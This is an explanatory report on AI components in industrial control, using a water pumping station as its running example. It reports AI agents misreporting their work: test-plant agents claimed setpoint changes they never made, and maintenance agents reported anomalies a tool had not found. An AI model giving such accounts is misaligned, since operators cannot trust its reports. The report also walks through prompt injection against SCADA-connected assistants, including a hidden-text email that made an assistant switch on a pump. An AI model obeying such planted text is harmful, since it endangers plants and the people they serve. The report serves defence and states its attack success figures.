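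Faults and attacks are difficult to tell apart in practice. They can occur together, have similar effects and mask each other, according to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), which finds far less research on detecting both at once than on detecting or designing attacks. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for water-quality monitoring, labels ordinary faults separately from attacks so that researchers can check whether a model confuses them. Its faults are random noise, isolated spikes and readings stuck at the sensor's limit. None of these resembles an instrument that slowly goes wrong over several months, which is harder to notice.

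### How retraining can hide a fault

Suppose the tank's level sensor develops an error that grows by 0.05 m a week. The model's predictions are otherwise perfect, and the alarm threshold is still 0.2 m. The station could keep its original model or retrain it at the end of every week. Each new version would then learn to treat the error up to that point as normal.

| End of week | Sensor error | Residual with the original model | Residual with weekly retraining |
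|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 4 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m, at the threshold | 0.05 m |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.25 m, alarm | 0.05 m |
| 20 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m, alarm | 0.05 m |

The original model raises an alarm early in the fifth week, but the retrained model never does, because the error it has to detect is never more than one week's growth, a quarter of the threshold. After 20 weeks, the screen may show 3 m of water when the tank holds 2 m, and the pumps could run dry without the detector raising an alarm.

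Leaving a model on its old training data can be just as harmful as retraining it on bad data. Shi and colleagues examined five detectors on recordings from three test facilities, including SWaT, a small working water treatment plant used for security research. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on controllers, describes SWaT as having six stages and data from 51 sensors and actuators, recorded over seven days of normal operation and then four days that included attacks. Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 99% of the normal training readings fell below it. In the later recording, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of the normal readings. Normal behaviour had moved away from the training data within days, though the measurements could not show why.

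The fifth detector, GeCo, flagged only 1.3%. In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues describe how it derives readable models of the process from historical data and performs on a par with rules written by experts. One model can therefore drift severely at a plant where another barely drifts, so choosing a suitable model may reduce how often it has to be retrained.

Shi and colleagues then tested regular updates to the *reference*, the statistical description of normal residuals, without changing the detectors. They recalculated the reference every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data, but paused while there were unusually many alarms. They measured performance as the probability that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, updating every reference barely raised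 the average, from 0.751 to 0.759. Updating only the references that a screening test had marked as out of date raised it to 0.809.

Results varied widely around the averages. Updating made all eight sound references worse. GeCo's score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to chance. One attack in that recording lasted ten hours, enough to fill most of the 12-hour window, and pausing the updates did not always keep it out of the window. Of the seven outdated references, four improved and three got slightly worse.

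These results support retraining only when there is a reason to, but they don't provide a rule a plant could adopt today. The screening test used each complete recording, including data an operator would not yet have had. It also failed on a set of short batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 recordings it marked for an update improved. Sometimes a smaller change than retraining is enough. For one detector on SWaT, adjusting only the alarm threshold cut false alarms from about 80% of normal readings to 3.3%, and the detector still caught 71% of the attack readings.

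### Why most alarms are false

Even a well-trained detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the station's detector checks the tank once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of normal checks. Attacks take up 20 minutes of the year, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of the checks during them.

- There are 365 × 24 × 60 = 525,600 checks a year, and 525,580 of them are normal.
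- False alarms: 525,580 × 0.001 ≈ 526.
- True alarms: 20 × 0.9 = 18.
- Share of alarms that are real: 18 ÷ (18 + 526) ≈ 3%.

An operator who assumes that any given alarm is false will be right about 97% of the time, and may learn to ignore the detector. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with showing how this fallacy affects intrusion detection. It also cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

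About ten false alarms a week may be tolerable from one detector, but fifty such detectors would produce about 72 a day. More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Blakely, who judged the detectors at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, calculates that one check every 30 seconds produces about three false alarms a day, and that a 1% rate would produce 29. At the 80% false-alarm rate that Shi and colleagues found on SWaT, the station's detector would raise about 420,000 false alarms a year.

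A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually miss more attacks too. If the station cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and still caught 90% of attack minutes, about a quarter of its alarms would be real. The station could instead wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone. This filters out isolated errors, but not those caused by a ten-minute valve change, and it delays the response to a real attack.

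The same arithmetic makes detectors look better in research than they would in a plant. About 12% of the readings in the attack part of the SWaT data come from attacks, compared with 0.004% of the station's readings over the year. If the station had SWaT's share of attack readings, more than 99% of its detector's alarms would be real, even though the detector would be no better.

### What tests on water, power and thermal systems found

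Ozbek and colleagues used the SWaT data to measure how much contaminated training data a detector can tolerate. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings, then repeated the training with attack readings mixed in as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean data. In a separate test, they added random noise to some of the normal readings. They scored the detectors on clean data with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attack readings caught and has a maximum of 1.

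| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network tries to reproduce a short sequence of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how densely similar training examples cluster around it | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures its distance from similar training examples | 0.848 | 0.648 |
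| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Checks it against the main patterns in the whole dataset | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Measures how easily random splits of the data isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The best detectors on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. With just 1% contamination, the first three in the table lost at least half their score. One per cent of a year's records covers less than four days, so a single mislabelled incident could contaminate that much. Methods that compare a reading with individual examples suffer badly because an attack reading can closely match a contaminated example. PCA summarises the whole dataset, so a few bad records change it less. Random noise did little harm at the one strength the team tested.

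A detector can be robust to bad training data and still miss many attacks. The isolation forest performed no worse with bad training data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when trained on clean data. PCA missed 31% and took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 140 seconds for the neural network. That makes PCA a reasonable first choice when a plant's records may not be fully reliable, although this evidence comes from one dataset.

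Detecting attacks was also easier in this test than it would be in a real plant. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold with clean data in which they knew which readings were attacks, and few plants have such data. For most detectors, they divided the readings between training and testing at random, so a test reading could have been taken one second after a training reading. Hoque and colleagues measured how much this kind of shuffling can inflate a detector's score. Their detector used network traffic and electrical measurements from a power-grid dataset with five kinds of attack. It scored an F1 of 0.96 on shuffled data but 0.88 when the test data always came later than the training data, as it would in use.

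Moving from a simulator to real equipment can make a bigger difference. Blakely altered recordings from the sodium loop and the simulated chemical plant in the same ways and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When a sensor slowly drifted and sometimes dropped out, the better of the two neural detectors flagged all the affected readings on the simulator but only 10% on the real loop. The best of the older statistical methods flagged all the affected readings on both systems. An artificial oscillation in the flow was easy to detect on the simulator, but no method flagged more than 6% of the affected readings on the loop.

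The statistical methods did well on the drifting sensor, which is encouraging for the station's tank, but the dropouts may have made that fault easier to detect than a smooth error. The detectors' training data also came from the period in which Blakely tested them. Both processes ran almost entirely at a steady state, and Blakely expects neural methods to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. None of these figures covers an attacker who adapts to the detector. Studies of that threat, including another part of Hoque and colleagues' work, generally find that accuracy falls sharply.

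### Defences and what they cost

The most direct protection against a false reading is to measure the same quantity in a second way. The station could fit a pressure gauge at the base of the tank, where each metre of water adds about 0.1 bar. If the gauge is precise enough, a level error of 0.2 m would show up as a mismatch of 0.02 bar. The gauge should not share a cable, controller or password with the level sensor, or one intruder could falsify both. It also needs calibration, and when the two instruments disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. Sending a technician to look into the tank once a month costs little and would have revealed the fault in the example long before week 20.

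Physical laws provide another check without new hardware, because the level can change only as fast as water flows in and out. If the tank's floor covers 200 m², a rise of 0.3 m takes 60 m³ of water. At a station that moves about 0.5 m³ a minute, a reading that jumps 0.3 m within a minute must therefore be false. The same check is nearly useless against the slow fault. An error of 0.05 m a week corresponds to 10 m³, or 0.2% of the roughly 5,000 m³ that passes through in that time, and an ordinary flow meter may be wrong by more than that. The check also depends on the flow readings, which an intruder might falsify too.

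Combining different kinds of evidence helps with some of these gaps. In a simulated power grid, *RESILAGENT* (2026) found that a detector using both physical and network data separated attacks from normal operation better than one using physical data alone (by 3.1 percentage points) or network data alone (by 16.3), so most of the useful information was in the physical measurements. Using more than one detection method can also help. One of Blakely's detectors looked for rapid changes and rated a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy reading always fluctuates a little. PCA, which uses the values themselves, identified the stuck sensor perfectly.

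The station could guard against the retraining problem by keeping a frozen copy of an approved model and running it beside the retrained one. By week 10, the two predictions for the tank would differ by almost half a metre, which could trigger an inspection even though the newer model detects nothing unusual. Running a second model of this size takes little computing power. The bigger burden is the time staff spend on false alarms as the frozen copy ages, which the SWaT results suggest could become unbearable within days for some detectors. After a genuine change to the process, engineers therefore have to check the sensors and then renew the copy.

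Controlled retraining means that a person decides when a model may learn from new data. At the station, for example, an engineer would retrain the model after the crew installs a new pump, not just because a week has passed. Before retraining, the engineer would recalibrate the sensors and exclude data from periods with unexplained alarms. The engineer would then test the new model on a fixed set of past faults before replacing the old one. The test set should include a gradual sensor error, since a model can get better at predicting normal readings but worse at detecting faults. This work takes time and skill, and the old model stays in use until it is done. For a small waterworks without a data specialist, a simpler model that rarely needs retraining may be safer than a more accurate one that needs it every week.

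Records of where training data came from make it possible to undo a mistake. For each dataset, the station would note which sensors supplied the readings, when someone last calibrated them, and who exported or edited the file. CISA and its partners also want operators to know where their training data is stored and to control who can change it. Keeping the notes accurate takes some effort, but recording them takes negligible computing time. In the *RESILAGENT* simulation, adding a tamper-evident record took about a thousandth of the time the detector needed for its own calculation.

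Such records show whether someone changed a reading after the sensor sent it, but not whether the reading was accurate. Malikussaid and Sutiyo note that a compromised sensor can put a valid digital signature on false data. They suggest building the signing key into the sensor's hardware, which makes the sensor harder to impersonate but doesn't stop deposits on its surface from distorting the readings. The records are most useful once someone has found the fault. If the station discovers in week 20 that its level sensor is off by 1 m, engineers can use the calibration date to identify which weeks of data they can no longer trust, then rebuild the model from the readings before that date.

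## What changes when a language model can read plant data or issue commands?

False numbers can cause a predictive model to make errors. A language model also reads text, which can contain instructions that the model may follow. The pumping station's assistant searches manuals, maintenance notes and alarms, some of which come from suppliers and contractors. If the assistant can also issue commands, an instruction in one of those documents could cause it to change the speed of a pump.

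### From a question to a command

A language model produces only text. To read a pressure or change a setpoint it needs a *tool*, a small program that other software runs when the model requests it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the usual sequence, which at the station would look like this:

1. The operator asks why the pressure dropped last night.
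2. The software passes the model this question, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
3. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. Here it requests the night's readings from the pressure tag. (A tag is a named data point in SCADA, such as a measurement or a setpoint.)
4. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has already received.
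5. The model answers the operator or calls another tool.

Changing a setpoint works the same way, with a tool that writes to a tag instead of reading it. An agent can repeat this cycle many times without waiting for the operator.

Developers often connect language models to plant systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls a de facto standard for linking language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools to any compatible assistant. *WinCC V8 MCP Server* (Vogler, 2025) describes one for WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA product. It can read tags and write to many of them at once. A similar program, *WinCC Unified MCP Server*, also lets an assistant acknowledge and reset alarms. Engineers can download such servers, so connecting a chatbot to plant controls may take very little work.

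### Instructions and data in one stream

A PLC handles a pressure reading as a number, however strange the value, but a language model has no such separation between data and instructions. It receives the developer's instructions, the operator's question and the contents of any documents as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to ignore a command in the middle of a maintenance note.

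Prompt injection is text that a language model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect if the attacker puts it in an email, file or tool result that the assistant reads later. Indirect injection matters more in a plant because the attacker doesn't need access to the control room.

An attacker could hide injected text in many places in a plant. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for assistants that help run communications networks, puts it in tickets, alerts, device logs, written procedures and chat messages, and some of it poses as an approval or an emergency authorisation. A waterworks uses many of the same kinds of documents.

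Hostile text alone can't move a pump. At the station, an attack would have to get through several steps:

1. An attacker adds a sentence to a contractor's maintenance note, telling the assistant to lower the pressure setpoint from 4 bar to 2.
2. An operator asks the assistant to summarise the week's notes.
3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and writes a tool call with the new value.
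4. The tool has permission to write to the setpoint tag.
5. Nobody reviews the call, or the software approves it automatically.
6. The PLC slows the pumps until the pressure reaches 2 bar, and houses on high ground may lose their water.

The station's assistant is only allowed to propose a setpoint, so the attack should stop at step 4. If someone later gives the assistant write access to save time, the only remaining safeguard is the review in step 5.

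### The WinCC demonstration

In July 2025 the blogger veganmosfet demonstrated almost exactly this sequence on a mock-up of WinCC (*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*). An MCP server for WinCC V8 connected the mock-up to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, which was running the Claude Sonnet 4 model.

In the scenario, an engineer used one assistant for both email and SCADA. An email arrived with a PDF that looked like an ordinary salary request but also contained instructions in small white letters on a white background. When the engineer asked for a summary, the assistant summarised the salary request correctly and then sent a command to switch on a pump.

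No confirmation appeared because the engineer, tired of being asked, had earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of request. This is approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading because nearly every request is harmless. Operators who see mostly false alarms can develop a similar habit. A standing approval is worse than a careless click because it also covers future requests.

The damaged machines in the blog post are fictional, since the mock-up had no real pump. A single demonstration can't establish a success rate, and newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4. But the demonstration does show that an attacker may not need a stolen password or a software flaw. The MCP server worked as designed, and veganmosfet blames the way agents handle untrusted text.

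### How often injections succeed in industrial documents

A study from November 2026 gives success rates for a related problem. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, asked language models to produce six kinds of industrial document:

- standardised product descriptions
- hazard summaries for chemicals
- maintenance work orders
- comparisons of suppliers' offers
- quality-control reports
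- customs classifications

The team hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Depending on the trial, the instruction told the model to ignore its task, leave out information, change a fact, break the required format or reveal confidential details. The injected instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

Attack success rates varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, all small models that a company can run on its own computers. The rate was 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the paper lists as version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

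In the maintenance task, the closest to plant operation, the models turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, and 64.0% of the attacks succeeded. Instructions to change a fact worked 97% of the time, compared with 27% for instructions to leave something out. At the pumping station, a false statement that a technician replaced a worn bearing last week could lead a planner to postpone the repair. Even Claude Sonnet accepted false facts in 45% of trials across all tasks. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to change a fact resembles an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore the task is openly suspicious.

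These rates don't transfer directly to plant control. The documents were synthetic, and the models had no tools, so no trial could have changed a setpoint. In half the trials the attacker could add text to the prompt itself, which is harder in practice than altering a document. Instructions hidden in documents succeeded 57.0% of the time. The team also measured success by searching each output for signs of the injection, so a warning that quoted the false detail could be counted as a successful attack.

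Three of the five models were small and dated, so a plant that uses a current frontier model would probably see fewer crude attacks succeed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of hostile text in security logs, also reports that production models now resist simple direct injections much better. But a plant that keeps its data on site may still choose a small model, and a determined attacker could adapt the wording until it works. The study tested neither case in a real plant.

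### Errors without an attacker

Language models also make mistakes when none of their input is deceptive. The best evidence from real equipment is in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), where Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on a South Korean test plant that dries air for industrial use. The plant has commercial equipment and a PLC, and several research groups use it every day.

Before giving the agents control, the researchers tested four models on nine tasks from the plant's records. Each task contained a trap, a plausible misreading of the data. When the models saw only PLC addresses and raw numbers, they avoided the main trap in about 6% of trials. A raw value of 412 might mean 4.12 bar or 41.2°C, and a model without the unit may guess. The success rate rose to 60.5% when the models also saw names, units and data-quality flags, and to 80.2% with a written description of the plant. When the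 plant's journal of past incidents was available only through a search tool, the models used that tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, so they usually worked without that information.

In 14 live runs, the agents had to slightly raise either the air humidity or the temperature of a chamber, and they reached the target range in 12. Separate software checked every command before it reached the PLC and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change, nine would have exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The test design partly explains the refusals, because the agents didn't know in advance which setpoint they could use. Eleven of the refused commands concerned a chilled-water setpoint that the plant's own notes recommend adjusting for this purpose, so an agent can exceed its permission while following sensible technical advice.

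The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, with readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it saw twice that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. For GLM-5.2, a large open model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the data the agent had just seen. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which checked the plant before every response, the range was 4% to 19%.

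Similar errors appear in maintenance work. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, collected 225 records of agents performing industrial tasks such as finding anomalies and preparing work orders. Human reviewers found at least one invented or unsupported step in 68.3% of them. In one case, a user asked about unusual water flow in a chiller. The anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. Someone who read only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

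The records all come from one test system, and reviewers sometimes disagreed with an automated judge about what counted as an error, so the 68.3% is not a general failure rate for industrial agents. Some of the errors were also about scope, such as an agent answering a different question from the one the user asked.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a safe action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommends a step that breaks procedure or depends on a suspect flow reading. The paper proposes judging the action separately from the diagnosis, and it accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. Under its rules, an agent cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation requires it. The destroyed controller in Forescout's test shows how much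 damage one wrong action can do.

### Official caution and the case for wider use

CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Their position still allows an assistant to search manuals or suggest an efficient setpoint, provided other systems keep the process safe.

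Companies that sell industrial agents see a larger role. In May 2025 Siemens announced agents that execute entire processes "without human intervention", though users choose which tasks to delegate. Siemens (2026) reported that customers had cut manual effort by 95% and resolved production issues 85% faster. According to Manufacturing Digital's *How Siemens Deployed One of the First Industrial AI Agents*, the company also credits its Eigen agent with efficiency gains of up to 50% in automation engineering.

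The retirement of veteran operators is another argument for using agents. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes agents meant to find faults before conventional alarms do and help the remaining staff fix them. If an agent notices a failing pump a day before a tired night shift would, not using it also carries a risk.

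All of these figures and promises come from sellers, and most concern engineering work or troubleshooting, where a person can check the result before it affects the process. They provide little evidence about live control. Vendors are now moving towards live control, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) shows. Researchers who favour industrial agents are often more cautious. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) calls general-purpose agents insufficient for highly reliable industrial use, partly because an early error can spread through later steps. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds that agents' proposals rarely come with explicit checks against interlocks and the physics of the process.

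The Korean results support part of each position. The agents usually achieved their goal, but only behind software that refused two-fifths of their commands.

### Read-only access

veganmosfet recommends read-only access as the default. It would have prevented the WinCC attack at little cost, since summarising an email requires no access to a pump. The restriction has to apply to the account and tools that the assistant uses, because an instruction telling the model not to write is just more text. It should also cover less obvious actions. An assistant that acknowledges an alarm leaves every setpoint alone but may stop an operator from noticing a fault.

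A language model with read-only access can still give people false advice. The models in the document study produced false work orders without access to equipment. A model that can read plant data and send messages may also leak the data.

### Narrow tools

To let an assistant do more, a plant can give it a few specific tools instead of general write access. The station could provide one that only proposes a night-time pressure. The assistant would then have no tool to carry out an injected instruction to stop a pump.

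Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks in which an agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. The table shows how their five types of attack would apply to the station and gives the results for two defences that check tool calls, Progent and Melon.

| What the hostile text changes | Example at the station | Result of checking tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tool | The operator requests a reading, but the assistant tries to change a setpoint | Attacks almost never succeeded |
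| Orders in a document the user told the agent to follow | A maintenance procedure contains an extra command | Attacks almost never succeeded |
| A value | The assistant copies a false pressure into a valid proposal | Little or no improvement |
| A condition | A note falsely says that a pump is out of service, so the assistant follows the wrong plan | Little or no improvement |
| A calculation | The assistant picks the highest suitable pressure instead of the lowest | Little or no improvement |

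Checks of this kind can verify that a tool is allowed, but not that the agent had a good reason to use it. Progent also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks to below 30%, and a third defence, Task Shield, made the agent take about three times as long. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so current models may do better. Limits on the setpoint itself, covered in the next section, can restrict the harm from a false value.

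### Approval of each action

Asking an operator to approve each change can catch a bad value that passes every automatic check, but only if the operator has the time and information to judge the request. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences, 10 of which rely on people, but did not settle how willing and able users are to do what these defences require. None of the experiments described here measured how often a plant operator approves a harmful proposal.

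The station can make careful approval easier by requiring it only for process changes and disabling "always accept" for those changes. The approval screen should take the current value directly from SCADA and the proposed value from the tool call, not rely on the assistant's account, because one of the Korean agents reported confirmations of changes that had never happened. Approval should also come through a separate button or system, because an attacker can write "the shift manager has approved this" in a maintenance note.

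These measures slow the work down, and they don't help an operator who lacks the knowledge to see that a plausible value is wrong.

### Separating untrusted text from command rights

The station could use two assistants. One would read email and outside documents but have no connection to SCADA, while the other would have plant tools but no access to email. This separation would also have stopped the WinCC attack. It offers less protection during troubleshooting, because the second assistant still needs maintenance notes and alarm messages, which an attacker may be able to alter.

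In more elaborate designs, the agent plans its actions from the operator's request before it reads any untrusted text, so hostile text cannot add a step to the plan. Hostile text can still supply a false value for a permitted step, as *SPA* (2026) points out, and this requires no explicit instruction. Fixed plans are also poorly suited to tasks in which each step depends on what the assistant has found so far, such as working out why a pump is vibrating. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot support such tasks without human help.

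MCP makes separation harder because one assistant can connect to several servers, such as one for email and one for SCADA. Maloyan and Namiot found that the protocol lets servers claim permissions without proof and spreads trust from one server to another. Their extension, which checks permissions and the origin of messages, reduced the share of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible for an assistant that answers questions.

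A success rate of 12.4% is still high for equipment that supplies a town with water. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten emails to an assistant that relied on this defence alone would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.876¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

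## How should an AI component be connected so that its failure cannot endanger the process?

Prompt injection defences let some attacks through, and predictive models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. A plant therefore has to connect an AI component so that the process stays safe even when the component is wrong or under an intruder's control. Whether it does depends on how plant data reaches the component and how the component's output is handled on its way back to the plant.

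Much of the practical advice comes from CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Under *zero trust*, nobody gets access just for being inside the network. The system checks each user and device, and defenders assume that an intruder has already broken in. The guide covers operational technology in general, not AI, and warns against applying office versions of zero trust to plants unchanged.

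### Sending data out of the plant

Suppose the company moves the pumping station's maintenance model to a server in its offices, where the planners work. The data could then travel like this:

1. The PLC reads the sensors on the pumps. SCADA collects the readings and stores them in the historian.
2. At night the historian opens a connection to a second database in the industrial DMZ and copies the day's readings into it.
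3. The maintenance model reads the copy and sends its estimate to a planner on the office side.

If the historian pushes data out to the office server, an intruder who takes over that server can steal or falsify the copy, which may mislead the planner, but has no standing route towards the PLC. If the server queried the historian directly, the firewall would have to accept connections from the offices at any hour, and the intruder would inherit that access. In their AI guidance, CISA and its partners recommend having the historian push the data. They also suggest exporting only the features or summaries that the model needs. Daily vibration summaries might be enough to estimate wear, and a thief would learn less from them than from second-by-second readings.

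A connection used to push data out still carries replies back. A *data diode* can physically carry data in only one direction, typically because one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. No stolen password or software flaw on the office side can get a command through it.

A diode's receiver can't request lost data again, so the sender has to transmit data more than once or add error-correcting codes. Many network protocols require replies, so they need extra software on both sides of the diode. Staff also can't install a new model through an outward diode, so they may start carrying updates in on USB sticks. The zero trust guide by CISA and its co-authors calls removable media a significant route for attackers and advises plants to verify digital signatures on the files and to restrict and audit the use of these media.

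A broker is usually more flexible. This program in the industrial DMZ passes messages from one side to the other, so the historian and the model never connect directly. But a broker is ordinary software that both networks rely on, and a badly configured one could expose data much as LogixAI's open database did.

Updates have to travel inward. For security software, the zero trust guide's authors recommend a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates and passes them on, so that plant computers never contact the vendor. The station could handle new model files the same way. Its three components would then have these connections:

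| Component | How data reaches it | What it sends back | What an intruder on its computer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-detection model | From its own current and vibration sensors, without a network link to the PLC | One alarm signal | Hide a fault or raise false alarms |
| Maintenance model | From the nightly copy in the DMZ | An estimate for the planner | Steal data or cause a late repair |
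| Language-model assistant | From a copy of alarms, notes and historian data | Proposals that wait for approval | Give false advice or propose a bad setpoint |

### Identities and permissions

Each component also needs its own account. The zero trust guide advises against any direct connection between the systems that manage office accounts and plant accounts. A plant that manages accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory should have its own directory, fully separate from the office's, because attackers such as the group Volt Typhoon steal Active Directory credentials from office networks.

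Least privilege means an account has only the permissions its task requires. CISA and its co-authors suggest setting these permissions for individual data tags where possible. The station's assistant could read most tags but write to only one, a "proposed pressure" tag that the PLC ignores until an operator approves the value.

Many older PLCs can't distinguish between accounts, so the plant has to block forbidden requests before they reach the PLC. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, each message contains a code for reading or writing. A gateway that understands Modbus can pass an AI component's read requests and block its write requests. The gateway should run on a different device from the model, because otherwise an intruder on the model's computer could switch it off.

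A supplier who retrains the fault-detection model temporarily needs more permissions than the model has. The supplier's engineer would log in through a *jump host*, a hardened computer in the DMZ that is the only entrance for remote users. The jump host would require a second proof of identity and record the session. The station would activate the engineer's account for the agreed two hours and give it access to the model's computer but not the PLC.

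Temporary access has to be quick to obtain, or staff may set up unofficial connections. The plant also needs emergency "break-glass" accounts for when normal login fails. These accounts are a deliberate weakness, which the guide allows because access controls must not endanger safety. It recommends short lifespans and strict auditing for them.

Contracts can support these controls. In the AI guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant cloud connection. They also want operators to control when AI features are on and want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

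### How well plants separate their networks

Many plants may have to rearrange their networks first. An analysis published by Forescout in September 2026 found that only 13% of operational technology (OT) network segments, the parts into which companies divide their networks, are fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026).

Forescout classified more than 2.5 million devices in 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations, according to 三村 (2026) in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク*. Of the segments with at least one OT device, 13% contained only OT devices. Calling these "fully isolated" overstates the finding, because Forescout did not test the firewalls or access rules around the segments, and an OT-only segment may still accept connections from elsewhere. For the same reason, the other 87% are not necessarily open to attack. Placing an AI server next to a PLC could turn an OT-only segment into a mixed one.

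Mixing different devices in a segment still gives intruders more places to start. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 2% of segments with network cameras contained nothing else, and that cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers. Forescout has a commercial interest in such findings, since its *Network Segmentation* page advertises a product for dividing networks. Its public summary also doesn't break the results down by region or say when the data were collected, so the 13% may not apply to any particular industry.

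### Following a command inward

The assistant's proposals travel towards the equipment, so they need more checks than outgoing data. Suppose the setpoint is 4 bar one afternoon and the assistant proposes 9 bar because it misread a unit or followed a hostile instruction in a maintenance note. The station's engineers permit setpoints from 4 to 6 bar during the day and a lower range at night. They also limit changes to 0.2 bar a minute, because sudden changes can send damaging surges through the pipes.

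1. The assistant writes 9 bar to the proposal tag.
2. A checking program outside the assistant confirms the sender and the unit, then compares the value with the permitted range. It rejects 9 bar and alerts the operator.
3. If the assistant had proposed 5 bar, the operator would see that value beside the current one and could approve it from their own account.
4. The PLC would check the range again and raise the setpoint by 0.2 bar a minute, reaching 5 bar after five minutes.
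5. The safety system would measure the pressure with its own sensor throughout and stop the pumps at 7 bar.

The PLC repeats the range check in case an intruder bypasses the checking program. Its limits should apply to every setpoint, regardless of the source. Only an engineering account should be able to change these limits, and no AI component should be able to use that account.

The checking program could instead trim 9 bar to 6, the highest pressure the limits allow. The setpoint would then climb from 4 bar to 6 over ten minutes, although nobody had judged that the town needed 6 bar. A fixed hole in a pipe leaks about 22% more water at 6 bar than at 4, since the flow rises with the square root of the pressure (√1.5 ≈ 1.22), and a weak pipe might burst. Trimming would also turn an obvious error into a plausible command. Rejecting the value keeps the pressure at 4 bar and alerts the operator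 that something is wrong.

Trimming makes more sense than rejection for a controller that makes many small corrections. If it requests 6.02 bar when the setpoint is 5.7 and the limit is 6, then 6 bar is probably closer to what the process needs than 5.7. The controller also needs a signal that its command was trimmed, or it may keep increasing its request to correct an error that the limit prevents it from correcting. A plant could combine the methods by trimming requests up to 0.1 bar outside the range and rejecting anything further out. For an assistant that makes a few proposals a day, rejection alone is easier to understand and test.

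### Harm within the limits

The range and the rate limit apply to each command separately, so a series of permitted commands can still do damage. For example, if an operator has given the assistant standing approval, an intruder could make it raise the pressure to 6 bar, lower it to 4 and repeat. If each change takes 10 minutes, the pipes would go through 72 cycles a day, when they might normally go through one. Repeated stress can crack old pipes and joints, and the safety system would not act because the pressure would stay below the 7 bar that triggers it.

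Permitted values can also be harmful in the wrong conditions. A setpoint of 6 bar may be safe when the supply tank is full but not when it is nearly empty, because the higher pressure drains the tank faster and the pumps could run dry.

Engineers can add rules for these cases. They could cap the setpoint's total movement at 4 bar a day, enough for one full rise and fall, and forbid increases when the tank is low. The software that protected the Korean air-drying plant had a similar limit on total change. But each rule covers only a problem that somebody foresaw, and it can block changes that operators need to make. A burst main or a large fire may call for several pressure changes in an hour, so operators need a way, unavailable to the assistant, to exceed the daily cap.

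### Why the safety system must stay independent

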